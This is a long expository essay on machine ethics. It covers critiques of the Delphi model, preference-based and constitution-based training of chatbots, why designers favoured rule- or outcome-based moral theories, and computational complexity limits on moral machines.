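The central objection to Delphi relies on the difference between descriptive and normative ethics. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, defines *descriptive* ethics as the study of people's actual moral beliefs and behaviour, and *normative* ethics as the study of what is right and wrong. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as descriptive. Talat and colleagues reply that an answer like "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user, whatever the system's makers intended. They add that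 people's opinions are normally described with a survey, and that describing them doesn't require a "moral textbook".

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgements. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight. Moral questions have no such measurement, and a majority can be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in parts of Europe. Moral views improve through argument, as they did over slavery, but a user cannot argue with a trained model. The crowdworkers did not know how others would reuse their answers, so no identifiable person is responsible for a verdict. Talat and colleagues would rather have machines that are safe without moral reasoning, as a seat belt is.

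Jiang and colleagues replied to these counterarguments in a section of their revised paper and in the journal article. They link Delphi to a 1951 proposal by the American political philosopher John Rawls to look for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases, and argue that learning from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing principles does. They release the data without endorsing the judgements in it, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide anybody's daily decisions. They defend including manners by citing psychologists who find no clear line between moral and conventional norms, but this does not answer the complaint about medical matters. Talat and colleagues had complained that the first version represented almost only computer scientists, and the revised version lists a philosopher, Regina Rini, among its contributors.

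The change in how Delphi is described answers part of the criticism. The revised preprint describes it as trained to reason about descriptive ethical judgements, while the journal article describes it as trained to predict the judgements of US participants. A user who reads "most people in this group would call that rude" learns a fact and can disagree with the group. But Delphi's output remained "it is rude". The objection about averaging applies when a prediction is used as a verdict, and the article leaves open whether a successor might give people moral advice directly.

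### How rules came back

Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct people's judgements, since whole societies can share a prejudice. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for adjusting principles and judgements until they fit each other. Awad and colleagues propose a version for computers and illustrate it with the allocation of donated kidneys. An algorithm might reasonably give priority to patients in better general health. Testing could then show that this disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, and the designers would revise the principle and test again.

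Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections of this sort. For the first, they selected about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race and gender, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrected answers reduced the share of rights that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The second correction, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written rules. It handles a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" in four steps:

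1. It rewrites the query in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, and applies ten moral rules, including "do not kill".
3. It links verdicts that contradict one another. Here, Delphi approves of the greater good and condemns the genocide.
4. It discards the verdicts that fit worst with the rest and derives a final answer, which in this case is negative.

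The ten rules come from Bernard Gert, whose list James Gips had recommended to programmers in 1991. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally extreme queries from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the ordinary test. People can also inspect which rule or verdict decided a case. Delphi's original design rejected top-down principles, but the system needed some to deal with genocide. The rules did not replace the learned part, which was better at everyday cases.

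No single moral theory explains Delphi's own verdicts. After the team trained it further on 100 examples of utilitarian, rule-based or virtue-based judgement, it did better on each kind than the models it was built from. This suggests that Delphi has learned general moral associations that a designer can steer towards any of these theories.

### Language models trained on preferences

The companies behind current chatbots face Delphi's problem on a larger scale, since people ask chatbots for advice on all kinds of subjects. A standard technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the chatbot.

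A common version gives each answer a score and assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to call the nurse after her father refuses a dose of medicine. One answer advises respecting his refusal, the other advises calling, and 70% of raters prefer the first. The two answers' scores must then differ by about 0.85. Training rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the best result is to give the first with odds of (7/3)^(1/β) to 1. It then gives the first answer 70% of the time when β is 1 and almost 99% of the time when β is 0.2, so a low β nearly eliminates the answer that 30% of raters preferred.

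This is a numerical version of the objection about averaging. However, raters may prefer an answer that sets out both considerations and asks why he refused, in which case training will favour that answer. A chatbot can respond this way because it can hold a conversation, while the care robot had only two options.

In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a position paper for the 2025 symposium of the Norwegian AI Society, Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that today's AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because training maximises accuracy or reward. This confuses how a system is trained with the morality it learns. A utilitarian maximises people's well-being, whereas Delphi's training maximised agreement with labels, some of which condemn acts whatever their results. In training from human feedback, raters normally judge an answer without learning what happened to the person who followed it,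 so the reward measures their approval, which may not match how good the outcomes were.

### Language models trained on written principles

Developers also train models with written principles. In a method that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. A model then uses the same list to compare answers, a task human raters would otherwise do. OpenAI has trained models to reason about the text of its safety rules before they answer.

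OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's above those of developers and users. Some of its rules hold whatever a user asks, while others are defaults that users can change. This is close to a rule-based system with an order of priority. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 generally relies on good values and judgement rather than strict rules, explains the reasons behind its guidance, and describes the character the company hopes Claude will have. It also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. This is nearer to virtue ethics with a few strict rules added.

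In a program such as Ethan, the ranking of principles is in the code, and a model checker can confirm that the program follows it. A written constitution only influences a model's training, so developers have to test the model to find out whether it has acquired the character the constitution describes.

### Which way the verdicts lean

In a 2025 study, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several language models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. In the dilemmas that set a moral rule against a calculation of costs and benefits, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

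A second experiment, with 474 people, cast doubt on whether the models were following a rule when they refused to act for the greater good, even though the best-known rules forbid harmful actions. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People showed no such tendency. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

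A model whose verdict depends on whether the question is "should I call?" or "should I refrain from calling?" is following neither a rule nor a calculation of outcomes. Newer models may well no longer have this bias, but the experiment shows that a single set of answers is weak evidence of how a model reaches its verdicts. To find out whether a model follows rules or outcomes, researchers have to vary the wording and the stakes separately and see which changes alter the verdict.

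### Machine ethics and alignment research

Most of this recent work belongs to research on value alignment, also called AI alignment. Vishwanath and Slavkovik write that machine ethics draws on moral philosophy and tries to build ethical theories into machines. Alignment research relies more on political philosophy and social science, and looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept. They trace alignment back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure of a machine's purpose if they cannot interfere with its decisions.

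Researchers in these fields read each other's work, but unevenly. In 2016 Abel and colleagues discussed MedEthEx and Bringsjord's deontic logic alongside Bostrom's worries about superintelligence. Michael and Susan Anderson contributed to *Computational ethics*, as did Sydney Levine, who later worked on the Delphi journal article. But Vishwanath and Slavkovik find that alignment research on reinforcement learning has only a weak connection with ethics. They cite a 2025 paper by Lamberti and colleagues, who criticise the Delphi team for invoking Rawls while leaving out his account of justice. Lamberti and colleagues also criticise MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests whether agents behave badly to gain reward, for defining harm and power-seeking without a philosophical justification.

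Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither machine ethics nor alignment is closer to securing ethical behaviour. Machine ethics has no agreed theory, and its implementations seldom capture all of the theory they are based on. Researchers who align systems by consensus have to decide whose views count and when to retrain as those views change. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that alignment researchers could supplement consensus with norms written in logic, roughly as Delphi-Hybrid does.

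Their contrast between a field that implements ethical theories and one that collects preferences fits older work better than newer work. Vishwanath's own review found more reinforcement learning papers based on the values of particular people than on any one theory. One chatbot developer now writes about character in terms familiar from Aristotle.

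## Why most projects chose rules or outcomes

A chatbot whose character is described in writing runs on the same kind of computer as the rule-following programs of the 1990s. This casts doubt on the boldest explanation of why most systems use rules or outcomes, which is that computers cannot work with anything else. That explanation starts from Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer.

### Turing's machine

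In 1936 Turing wanted to define precisely what it means to calculate something by following instructions. He imagined a machine with four parts:

- a tape of unlimited length, made up of squares that each hold one symbol or nothing
- a head that reads and writes one square at a time
- a finite number of internal states
- a finite list of instructions

For one combination of state and symbol, each instruction specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. The machine runs until it reaches an instruction to stop.

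A tiny machine of this kind can apply the rule that a care robot must not override a competent patient's refusal. The first square holds 1 if the patient is competent, the second holds 1 if he refuses, and each holds 0 otherwise. The third square is blank, and the head starts on the first.

| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Move right | A |
| Start | 0 | Move right | B |
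| A | 1 | Move right | C |
| A | 0 | Move right | D |
| B | 0 or 1 | Move right | D |
| C | blank | Write 1 | Stop |
| D | blank | Write 0 | Stop |

If the patient is competent and refuses, the machine goes from Start to A to C and writes 1, meaning that the robot must not call the nurse. In every other case it writes 0. A machine that multiplies risks by utilities and compares the totals needs a much longer list of instructions, but they have the same form.

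Turing also described a *universal machine*, which reads another machine's instructions from its own tape and imitates that machine. This is the idea behind the programmable computer.

The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed steps. Nobody can prove it, because the idea of such a procedure is informal. The main evidence for it is that Alonzo Church, Turing and Emil Post defined the idea in very different ways and arrived at the same set of computable functions. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, rely on a much stronger version, in which a Turing machine can compute anything that the physical world can compute. They accept this provisionally and acknowledge that analogue machines, whose states vary continuously, might be an exception.

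### An argument from the model

The argument that computers limit machine ethics to rules and outcomes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer only carries out explicit procedures on symbols.
2. Applying moral rules and adding up outcomes are explicit procedures.
3. Character and case-by-case judgement are not.
4. A moral machine must therefore use rules or outcomes.

Writers on machine ethics usually give only part of this explanation. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, think the field has neglected virtue ethics because it "resists being formalized into a set of rules or computations". They suggest that duties resemble a program and that utilitarianism resembles a cost–benefit calculation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) likewise notes that duties neatly match the if-then statements in computer code.

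The conclusion is too strong, because Guarini's network and Truth-Teller ran on ordinary computers and used neither rules nor outcomes. The model also applies equally to every system in the 2020 survey, so it cannot explain why their designers made different choices. It also cannot explain why attempts to build virtuous machines became more common after 2018, since the limits Turing described had not changed.

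### Instructions and moral rules

The first premise is true, but it concerns the instructions that run a program, which need not be moral rules. A neural network turns a case into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. A programmer can write these steps in a few lines, and the lines are the same whether the network learns from ethicists' verdicts or from photographs of cats. Training changes only the weights, and somebody who read all of them would not find the rule "respect a competent refusal".

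Turing answered a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His opponents held that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. Turing replied that this confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is something a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour describes what a body does, such as squeaking when pinched. A computer's behaviour always follows laws, but the computer may have no rules of conduct.

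Génova and colleagues would disagree, because they hold that a trained machine, like a programmed one, ends up behaving mechanically according to a code of rules. In one sense they are right, since anyone could in principle list the machine's output for every input. If a case consists of two yes-or-no facts, the list has four lines, but with 30 such facts it has more than a billion, and no ethicist would recognise it as a set of duties. If a list like that counts as moral rules, so does a list of everything a wise nurse would do, and the argument no longer excludes any moral theory.

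### Whether duties are easier to compute than character

A rule such as "do not harm a human being" becomes a procedure only once someone defines its terms. Génova and colleagues show how much work this takes by going through Asimov's first law.

The robot has to recognise human beings, which is difficult when people have reasons to deceive it, as armies do when they set out decoys. It is even harder if the law also protects animals or intelligent machines, because the robot cannot determine by physical measurement which beings deserve respect.

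A robot also has to predict the harm its actions will cause. If only immediate effects counted, a killer robot could arrange for its victim to die a week later and escape blame. Any longer limit, such as a month or a year, would be just as arbitrary. Génova and colleagues note that older ethical traditions avoid much of this problem by judging intentions, but the designer then has to explain what it means for a robot to intend something.

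Finally, the robot has to rank the results. A robot looking after a child must compare the pleasure of a game with the pleasure of a sweet, and both with the child's health and education. The usual solution is a weighted average, with weights that someone chooses more or less arbitrarily.

A machine with a virtuous character would face all three problems, because it would also have to recognise people and foresee harm. The second premise therefore overstates the advantage of rules. A program can easily apply a rule to a finished description of a case, but most of the difficulty lies in producing the description.

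The third premise is also doubtful. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) considers the objection that virtue ethics resists formal treatment because it concerns persons and traits, and responds by formalising part of the theory, namely how a learner acquires traits from people it admires. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) proposes that engineers ask how to build a machine whose constitution makes it act appropriately in any situation, instead of looking for an algorithm that picks the right action. Turing's model does not prevent an engineer from trying this, and repeated training is one obvious way to do it.

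These designs reduce character to a few numbers or a habit of imitation, which is hardly what Aristotle meant, but rule-based systems simplify Kant just as much. A standard strict enough to exclude these designs would exclude rule-based systems too. If a program that follows a list of duties written by someone else counts as deontological, one that trains its own dispositions should count as an attempt at virtue.

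### Whether ethics is a computable function

Some critics think the problem is computing ethics at all, whichever theory a designer picks. Génova and colleagues ask whether ethics is a computable function, meaning that some machine could give the right output for every input. They answer that it would be computable if ethics were only a matter of following a code, but that ethics is more than that.

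Their main argument is that people also reason about which problems are worth solving, whereas a program is given its goal. A computer is good at finding means to a goal, and they think this fits the view, which they trace to Descartes and Hume, that reason is a universal tool for solving problems.

Machine learning seems to offer a way around this. Génova and colleagues compare two ways a program can learn chess. It can play millions of games and record which positions led to victory, but this requires a definition of winning. Or it can copy grandmasters' moves without being given the goal of the game. A program can learn to mark essays in the second way. Teachers only pick the better of two essays, and training finds a formula that reproduces their choices.

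The Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same idea to driverless cars. It asked people whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone, and collected 40 million responses. Génova and colleagues object that the researchers must first decide whom to ask. Excluding sadists requires a moral standard that did not come from the data. If the researchers include everyone, the result describes majority opinion, and nobody would accept a school curriculum that taught children to copy the majority.

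This is a strong objection to treating a poll as a moral authority. It is weaker against machine ethics in general, because the Andersons openly took their standard from ethicists and never claimed that the program had discovered it.

Génova and colleagues also propose "thou shalt not treat a person as a vector of numbers" as a first commandment of ethics. A case description does this, and they think it misses that each person is unique. But hospitals already describe patients by age, weight and blood pressure when they choose a dose, without insulting anyone. The practice becomes wrong when the numbers omit something that matters, such as the reason for a refusal. A designer can often add the missing feature once somebody points it out. To show that ethics is not computable, Génova and colleagues would need to show that no list of features could be enough, and they do not.

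They also allow that robots may learn to do the right thing, but hold that only human beings can be good people. Many designers only want a robot that treats patients acceptably, so they would be content with that. The objection also applies equally to duties, utilities and trained networks, so it cannot explain why designers preferred some of these to others.

### Following a rule

Seo and Thorson, a communication scholar and a political scientist, start from the opposite assumption, that human moral reasoning is itself computation, and reach a different worry. If they are right, and Turing's model rules out character in machines, it also rules out character in people.

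Seo and Thorson describe a rule as a relation between a present situation and a desired future one. The rule "when shopping in a store, do not remove items without first paying" leaves gaps that a shopper fills in on the spot, such as whether this place is a store. Filling each gap takes further rules, most of which people are unaware of. They conclude that it is "rules all the way down", and that a computer could in principle carry out all of them.

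It is difficult to know whether a machine is following the right rules. An example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein shows why. A teacher gives a child the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks her to go on in the same way. She continues correctly to 20. Asked to start again at 1,000, she writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, and says she is still following the same rule, which was to add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. Her earlier answers are consistent with that rule, and any finite list of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules.

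A care robot that learns from examples has the same problem. Suppose ethicists approve of accepting a competent patient's refusal at risks of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. "Accept every competent patient's refusal" fits these verdicts, and so does "accept a competent patient's refusal unless the risk is above 20%". The two rules give different answers for a patient whose risk is 40%.

Seo and Thorson argue that a program's code does not settle which rule a robot is following, because code can contain errors and computers can break down, so a machine may not do what it was supposed to do. In their view, the standard has to come from a community that can correct mistakes. They therefore distinguish *rule-governed* behaviour, such as a rock falling, from *rule-following* behaviour, such as calculating a tip, which a person can get wrong.

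On this view, ethics requires ongoing conversation with people who maintain the rules and sometimes change them. Seo and Thorson argued that the language models GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C could not take part because they had learned from a fixed body of past text. Current chatbots can discuss and defend a moral verdict, so this part of the argument is dated. But a user's correction normally has no lasting effect on the model unless the developer uses it in further training.

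The Andersons' GenEth already includes a small version of this conversation, since an ethicist adds cases until the program's principle looks right. But only a handful of experts take part, and their corrections stop once the principle is in use. Seo and Thorson do not rule out a rule-following machine, but they worry that such machines would reason so fast, and be so easy to copy, that they might come to dominate human debate about ethics.

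The case of Stanislav Petrov helps explain the field's choices. He was the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system reported missiles coming from the United States. His orders were to pass the alert to his superiors. Petrov doubted it, partly because the report had cleared 28 or 29 security checks suspiciously quickly, and he correctly reported a malfunction instead. If thought is computation, some set of instructions would reproduce his decision, but no programmer would have known how to write it beforehand. Designers can build only the programs they know how to write or train. This limit is a more plausible reason for their choices than the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what programs exist.

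### What the founders say

Interviews with some of the field's founders give direct evidence about their motives. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, the interviewers asked Susan and Michael Anderson whether they belonged to the tradition of Hobbes, Leibniz and Turing, which holds that thinking is calculation. Susan said that ethics is computable in principle but doubted that all thought is, giving artistic ideas as a possible exception. Michael thought it was a stretch to conclude from making machines behave ethically that all thought is calculation.

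They chose duties for practical reasons. They began with medical ethics because the field is well established and its experts agree on the main principles. They kept to narrow domains, where few features matter. They also wanted a guarantee of good behaviour, and Michael Anderson could not see how anyone would get one from deep learning, which he described as a black box that learns from unvetted data.

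Turing's model plays a larger part in Colin Allen's account. In the interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Allen recalled that he was a philosopher of mind with some training in artificial intelligence, not an ethicist. Before he designed anything, he asked whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed, and this question later became the top-down approach.

Three people gave these recollections years afterwards. The Andersons' group built several of the rule-based systems in the survey, so their motives matter, but other designers may have had different ones.

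### Ease, habit and textbooks

Most published explanations are that rules and outcomes are easier to program. Vishwanath and colleagues write that following rules or calculating the best consequence is straightforward for a computer, and that this may be one reason most projects chose these approaches. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that general principles are easier to program than judgements about new cases, and that virtue ethics is too abstract to interpret in an application. They also report that Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor for armed robots, thinks models based on principles and acts allow stricter implementations.

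All of this is conjecture, because nobody has measured how long it takes to build the same system under different ethical theories. Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves warn that rules look easy at first but grow longer with every exception.

Designers may also have chosen rules or outcomes because these suited the techniques they already knew. Early artificial intelligence relied heavily on symbols and logic, which suit duties, and engineers who worked with optimisation already had a formula for outcomes. The survey's entries pair rules with logic and outcomes with optimisation, which is some evidence for this explanation, but the pairing does not show whether the technique or the theory came first. Tolmeijer and colleagues also ask future designers to give a better reason than familiarity for matching a technique to a theory.

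Textbooks usually present ethics as a choice between duty, consequences and virtue, which may also have narrowed the options that projects considered. This helps explain why particularism is rare and why Buddhist, Confucian or Ubuntu ethics hardly appear, even though a global initiative of the engineering body IEEE recommended exploring such traditions. It doesn't explain the neglect of virtue, which the textbooks do cover. The three categories also affect the counts of systems, because a system inspired by the human brain or by an economic principle is classified as "ambiguous".

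### The wish to verify

The Andersons' demand for a guarantee suggests that designers chose rules because other people can check them. Some groups clearly did, including Louise Dennis and her colleagues, who designed their aircraft agent so that a model checker could examine it.

The ease of checking rules does not explain why the field as a whole chose them. The survey's detailed table records a formal proof for only 10 of the 50 entries, and for only four of the 15 purely rule-based ones. Only about a third of the systems explain their output, which is the minimum an auditor would want. Designers may still have valued rules because people can read them, or hoped to add proofs later. But if checking had been the main motive, more designers would probably have checked their systems in some way.

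### Judging a machine by its answers

Turing influenced the field a second time through the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. In 1950 he set aside the question "Can machines think?" because answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something very different from human thinking, and replied that this need not trouble anyone if the machine plays the game well.

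The Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000, applies this approach to ethics. They first considered a conversation about morality, but that would favour a machine that talks well about reasons, and in some moral theories conduct matters more than explanations. Their interrogator therefore reads descriptions of actions. To set a higher standard than passing for human, they also suggested a comparative version, in which the interrogator picks the less moral action of each pair.

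Descriptions of actions leave out much of what separates moral theories. Suppose three care robots all call the nurse, one because it follows a rule, one because it has calculated the risks, and one because it has developed a caring disposition. The interrogator reads "the carer called the nurse" in all three cases, so a designer who worked hard to give the third robot a character would get no credit for it.

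In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Beavers (2011) argues that judging morality by outward behaviour alone endangers ethics itself. If behaviour is enough, conscience and intention become optional, and morality turns into a decision procedure that an engineer can implement. Beavers compares this with the change in the word "smart", which people now apply to phones that nobody would call thoughtful or wise. Defenders of the test can reply that people also judge strangers mostly by what they do. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and the debate continued in 2024 and 2025 in an exchange with the philosopher Diane Proudfoot.

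The Moral Turing Test explains the preference for rules and outcomes less well than it seems to. According to Beavers, judging systems by behaviour pushed the field towards mixed and virtue-based designs, because Kant's theory and utilitarianism had both run into practical problems. Learned systems can also be designed to pass the test. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes an agent in a simple simulated world that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The result also depends on the interrogators, who judge what is acceptable by their own moral views.

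Dilemmas probably had more influence on actual projects. Nallur found that simulated dilemmas were the most popular way to evaluate a system, and that engineers use them because they need some kind of benchmark. The trolley problem is the most popular. Nallur also lists "Cake or Death" and two other common dilemmas. In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk itself to save an object without knowing how much the owner values it. In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot discovers that it can persuade its patient to exercise by lying and using guilt.

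Each of the four dilemmas describes one choice at one moment, and most offer only two options. This suits programs that check acts against rules or compare results. It is a poor test of character because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether a machine is virtuous without knowing the reasons for its actions. Nallur reasonably guesses that the list reflects the biases of the technologists who use it, but designers may equally have picked these dilemmas because they suited systems they had already built.

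### Separate research clusters

Tolmeijer and colleagues also studied the field as a social group, using a scheme by the sociologist Richard Whitley, which rates a field by how uncertain its methods and goals are and how much its researchers depend on one another for results and reputation. They found that both the methods and the goals of machine ethics are uncertain. Its researchers depend heavily on their peers for recognition but need no shared equipment, since anyone with a computer can contribute.

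They suggest that the field may be what Whitley calls a "polycentric oligarchy", in which separate clusters of researchers confirm one another's assumptions and rarely talk to outsiders. They identify three clusters, which work on norms for groups of software agents, logical versions of ethical theories, and machine learning. They say these clusters appear "at first glance", and they did not analyse who cites or works with whom.

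Isolation alone should produce variety, so it cannot explain why most researchers settled on two families of theory. It could explain the pattern if each cluster kept to the theory that suited its tools. The seven papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues cite as examples fit this idea. Four of the five on norms and logic either use only rules or give rules priority over outcomes, and the fifth is ambiguous. Of the two on learning, one is outcome-based and the other is ambiguous. But seven papers chosen as examples are only weak evidence.

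### How researchers could test the explanations

| Explanation | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Rules and sums are easier to program | Ask several teams to build the same care robot under different theories, and compare the hours and errors |
| Designers used familiar techniques | Check which techniques they had published on before they turned to ethics |
| Textbooks narrowed the choice | Compare projects by designers trained in different moral traditions |
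| Designers wanted to verify their systems | Compare projects that need safety approval with projects that do not |
| Dilemmas favoured rules and outcomes | Introduce a benchmark of many linked situations, and see whether designers change theory |
| Clusters kept to their own theory | Map citations and co-authors, and see whether the choice of theory follows the map |

The easiest way to find out why designers chose a theory is to ask them. Tolmeijer and colleagues wrote to 45 designers to check the labels, and could have asked this too.

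Language models have also produced a rough natural experiment on why most projects chose rules or outcomes. A developer can now describe a character in ordinary sentences and train a model on the description, which makes virtue much easier to attempt, while Turing's limits and the textbooks have stayed the same. If earlier projects chose rules or outcomes mainly because they were easier, systems based on character should become more common. The virtue designs since 2019 and Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggest that this is happening. But the comparison is imperfect, because chatbot developers also have different customers and tests from the people who built care robots.

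## What a computer can decide about ethics, and at what cost

Turing's model allows designers to build rules, outcomes or character into a machine, but it limits which questions a program can answer and how quickly. These limits might make a perfectly moral machine impossible, or give designers a practical reason to prefer rules. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (journal version 2024) is the fullest study of these limits. It examines how much computation a computer would need to solve problems from each of the main moral theories.

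### Tractable, intractable and undecidable problems

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They count steps rather than seconds because a faster computer takes less time to do the same steps.

A problem is *tractable* if some procedure solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is *intractable* if the number of steps grows faster than that for every procedure that solves it. It is *undecidable* if no procedure gives the right answer for every input, even with unlimited time. The standard example is Turing's *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

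Most experts believe that a large group of problems is intractable, but no one has proved it. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains these problems using two classes, P and NP. P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means tractably. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number seems to be hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

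A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast procedure for it would give a fast procedure for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such procedure exists (P ≠ NP). A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include all of NP and probably more.

### From single actions to plans

Stenseke starts with the simplifying assumption that an outcome-based machine can look up the value of any action's outcome in one step. To find the best of *n* actions, the machine looks up each one and stores the best so far, which takes at most 3 + 5*n* steps.

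The work grows much faster if the machine can combine actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious but disgusting together. When a patient refuses his medicine, calling the nurse and phoning his daughter might each help, but doing both makes him feel outnumbered. The robot would have to evaluate every combination. Order can matter too, since asking the patient for his reasons before calling the nurse is different from asking him afterwards.

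| Possible actions | Single actions to compare | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With *n* possible actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and the number of ordered plans grows factorially, like *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. A computer that evaluated a million plans a second would need about ten seconds for every ordered plan that can be made from ten actions, and about 210,000 years for 20 actions.

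Limiting the length of plans removes most of this work. If the robot never does more than two things in a row, 20 actions give only 400 ordered plans. The rapid growth in computation also depends on the assumption that any combination of actions can have any value. If the values simply add up, the robot can take every action with a positive value, which requires checking each action only once. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, because most actions have little to do with one another.

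### Prediction, logic, other agents and learning

A real robot has to predict outcomes because it cannot look them up. One standard tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows which facts influence which others, and with what probabilities. Stenseke's network for the trolley problem has eight yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls the lever.

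Calculating the exact probability of one fact from the others is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it to within a guaranteed margin. The difficulty depends on how the facts in the network are connected. With 40 yes-or-no facts, the calculation takes roughly 160 steps if each fact depends only on the one before, but the program may have to go through about a trillion combinations if they all influence one another.

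Planning under uncertainty is even harder. Abel and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process to model an agent that did not know what people valued. Finding the best policy in such a model is PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) if the number of steps is fixed, and undecidable if it is unlimited.

Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where an unwatched child may get up to mischief. Deciding whom to watch is PSPACE-hard in the general version of this problem, and so is finding a plan guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one. A care robot looking after a ward at night has a similar problem.

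Rule-based machines also face hard computational problems. Even in a simple logic with only "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together is NP-complete. Deontic logic belongs to a richer family, modal logic. In several standard modal logics, deciding whether a statement holds in every possible situation is PSPACE-complete. A similar question is undecidable in one logic about what agents bring about, which some researchers use to express obligations.

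Designers can reduce the computation needed by asking simpler questions or using a less expressive language. Checking whether a statement holds in one fully described situation takes time proportional to the size of the problem. Governatori and colleagues built a tractable deontic logic by allowing only simple statements and their negations. The logic still distinguishes what nobody has forbidden from what somebody has explicitly permitted.

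When several agents act, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every finite game has at least one, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and finding the one that is best for the group is NP-hard, even approximately. If the agents can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, a computer can quickly find an arrangement that none of them has reason to break, though finding the best such arrangement is usually NP-hard in games with many players.

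A robot might also reason about what people think it will do. If it considers four models of those people at each of four levels of nesting ("she thinks that I think"), it has to solve 256 planning problems, and planning is already PSPACE-complete.

Limited abilities can help agents cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other from the start. Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable between players whose memories are too small to count the rounds.

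A trained network answers quickly, but someone must first collect the examples and pay for the training. An agent that learns by exploring, with no prior knowledge, may need a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of possible situations before it reaches its goal even once.

Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible.

### How far the conclusion reaches

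A perfect machine, in this sense, finds the exact best answer to every possible input. A robot that chose correctly in every situation it met would still be imperfect if it would have been too slow in one that never arose. Stenseke acknowledges that intractability matters little when the input is small. Most machine ethics projects have had small inputs. MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases, and Winfield's robot chose between about 30 moves.

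Stenseke also assumes that P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December 2026 that this was still unproved. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic had published computer-checked proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, that many experts regard as a step towards proving P ≠ NP.

Some of the results hold even if P equals NP. The undecidable problems would remain undecidable, and if each combination of actions can have any value, a machine must still examine every one, because any it skipped could be the best. The assumption that P differs from NP matters when a short description fixes all the values, since an efficient algorithm might otherwise find the best combination without examining them all.

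We would also learn less about actual machines than we might expect from a proof that P does or does not equal NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use. Even if P ≠ NP, existing programs could solve the cases that people care about.

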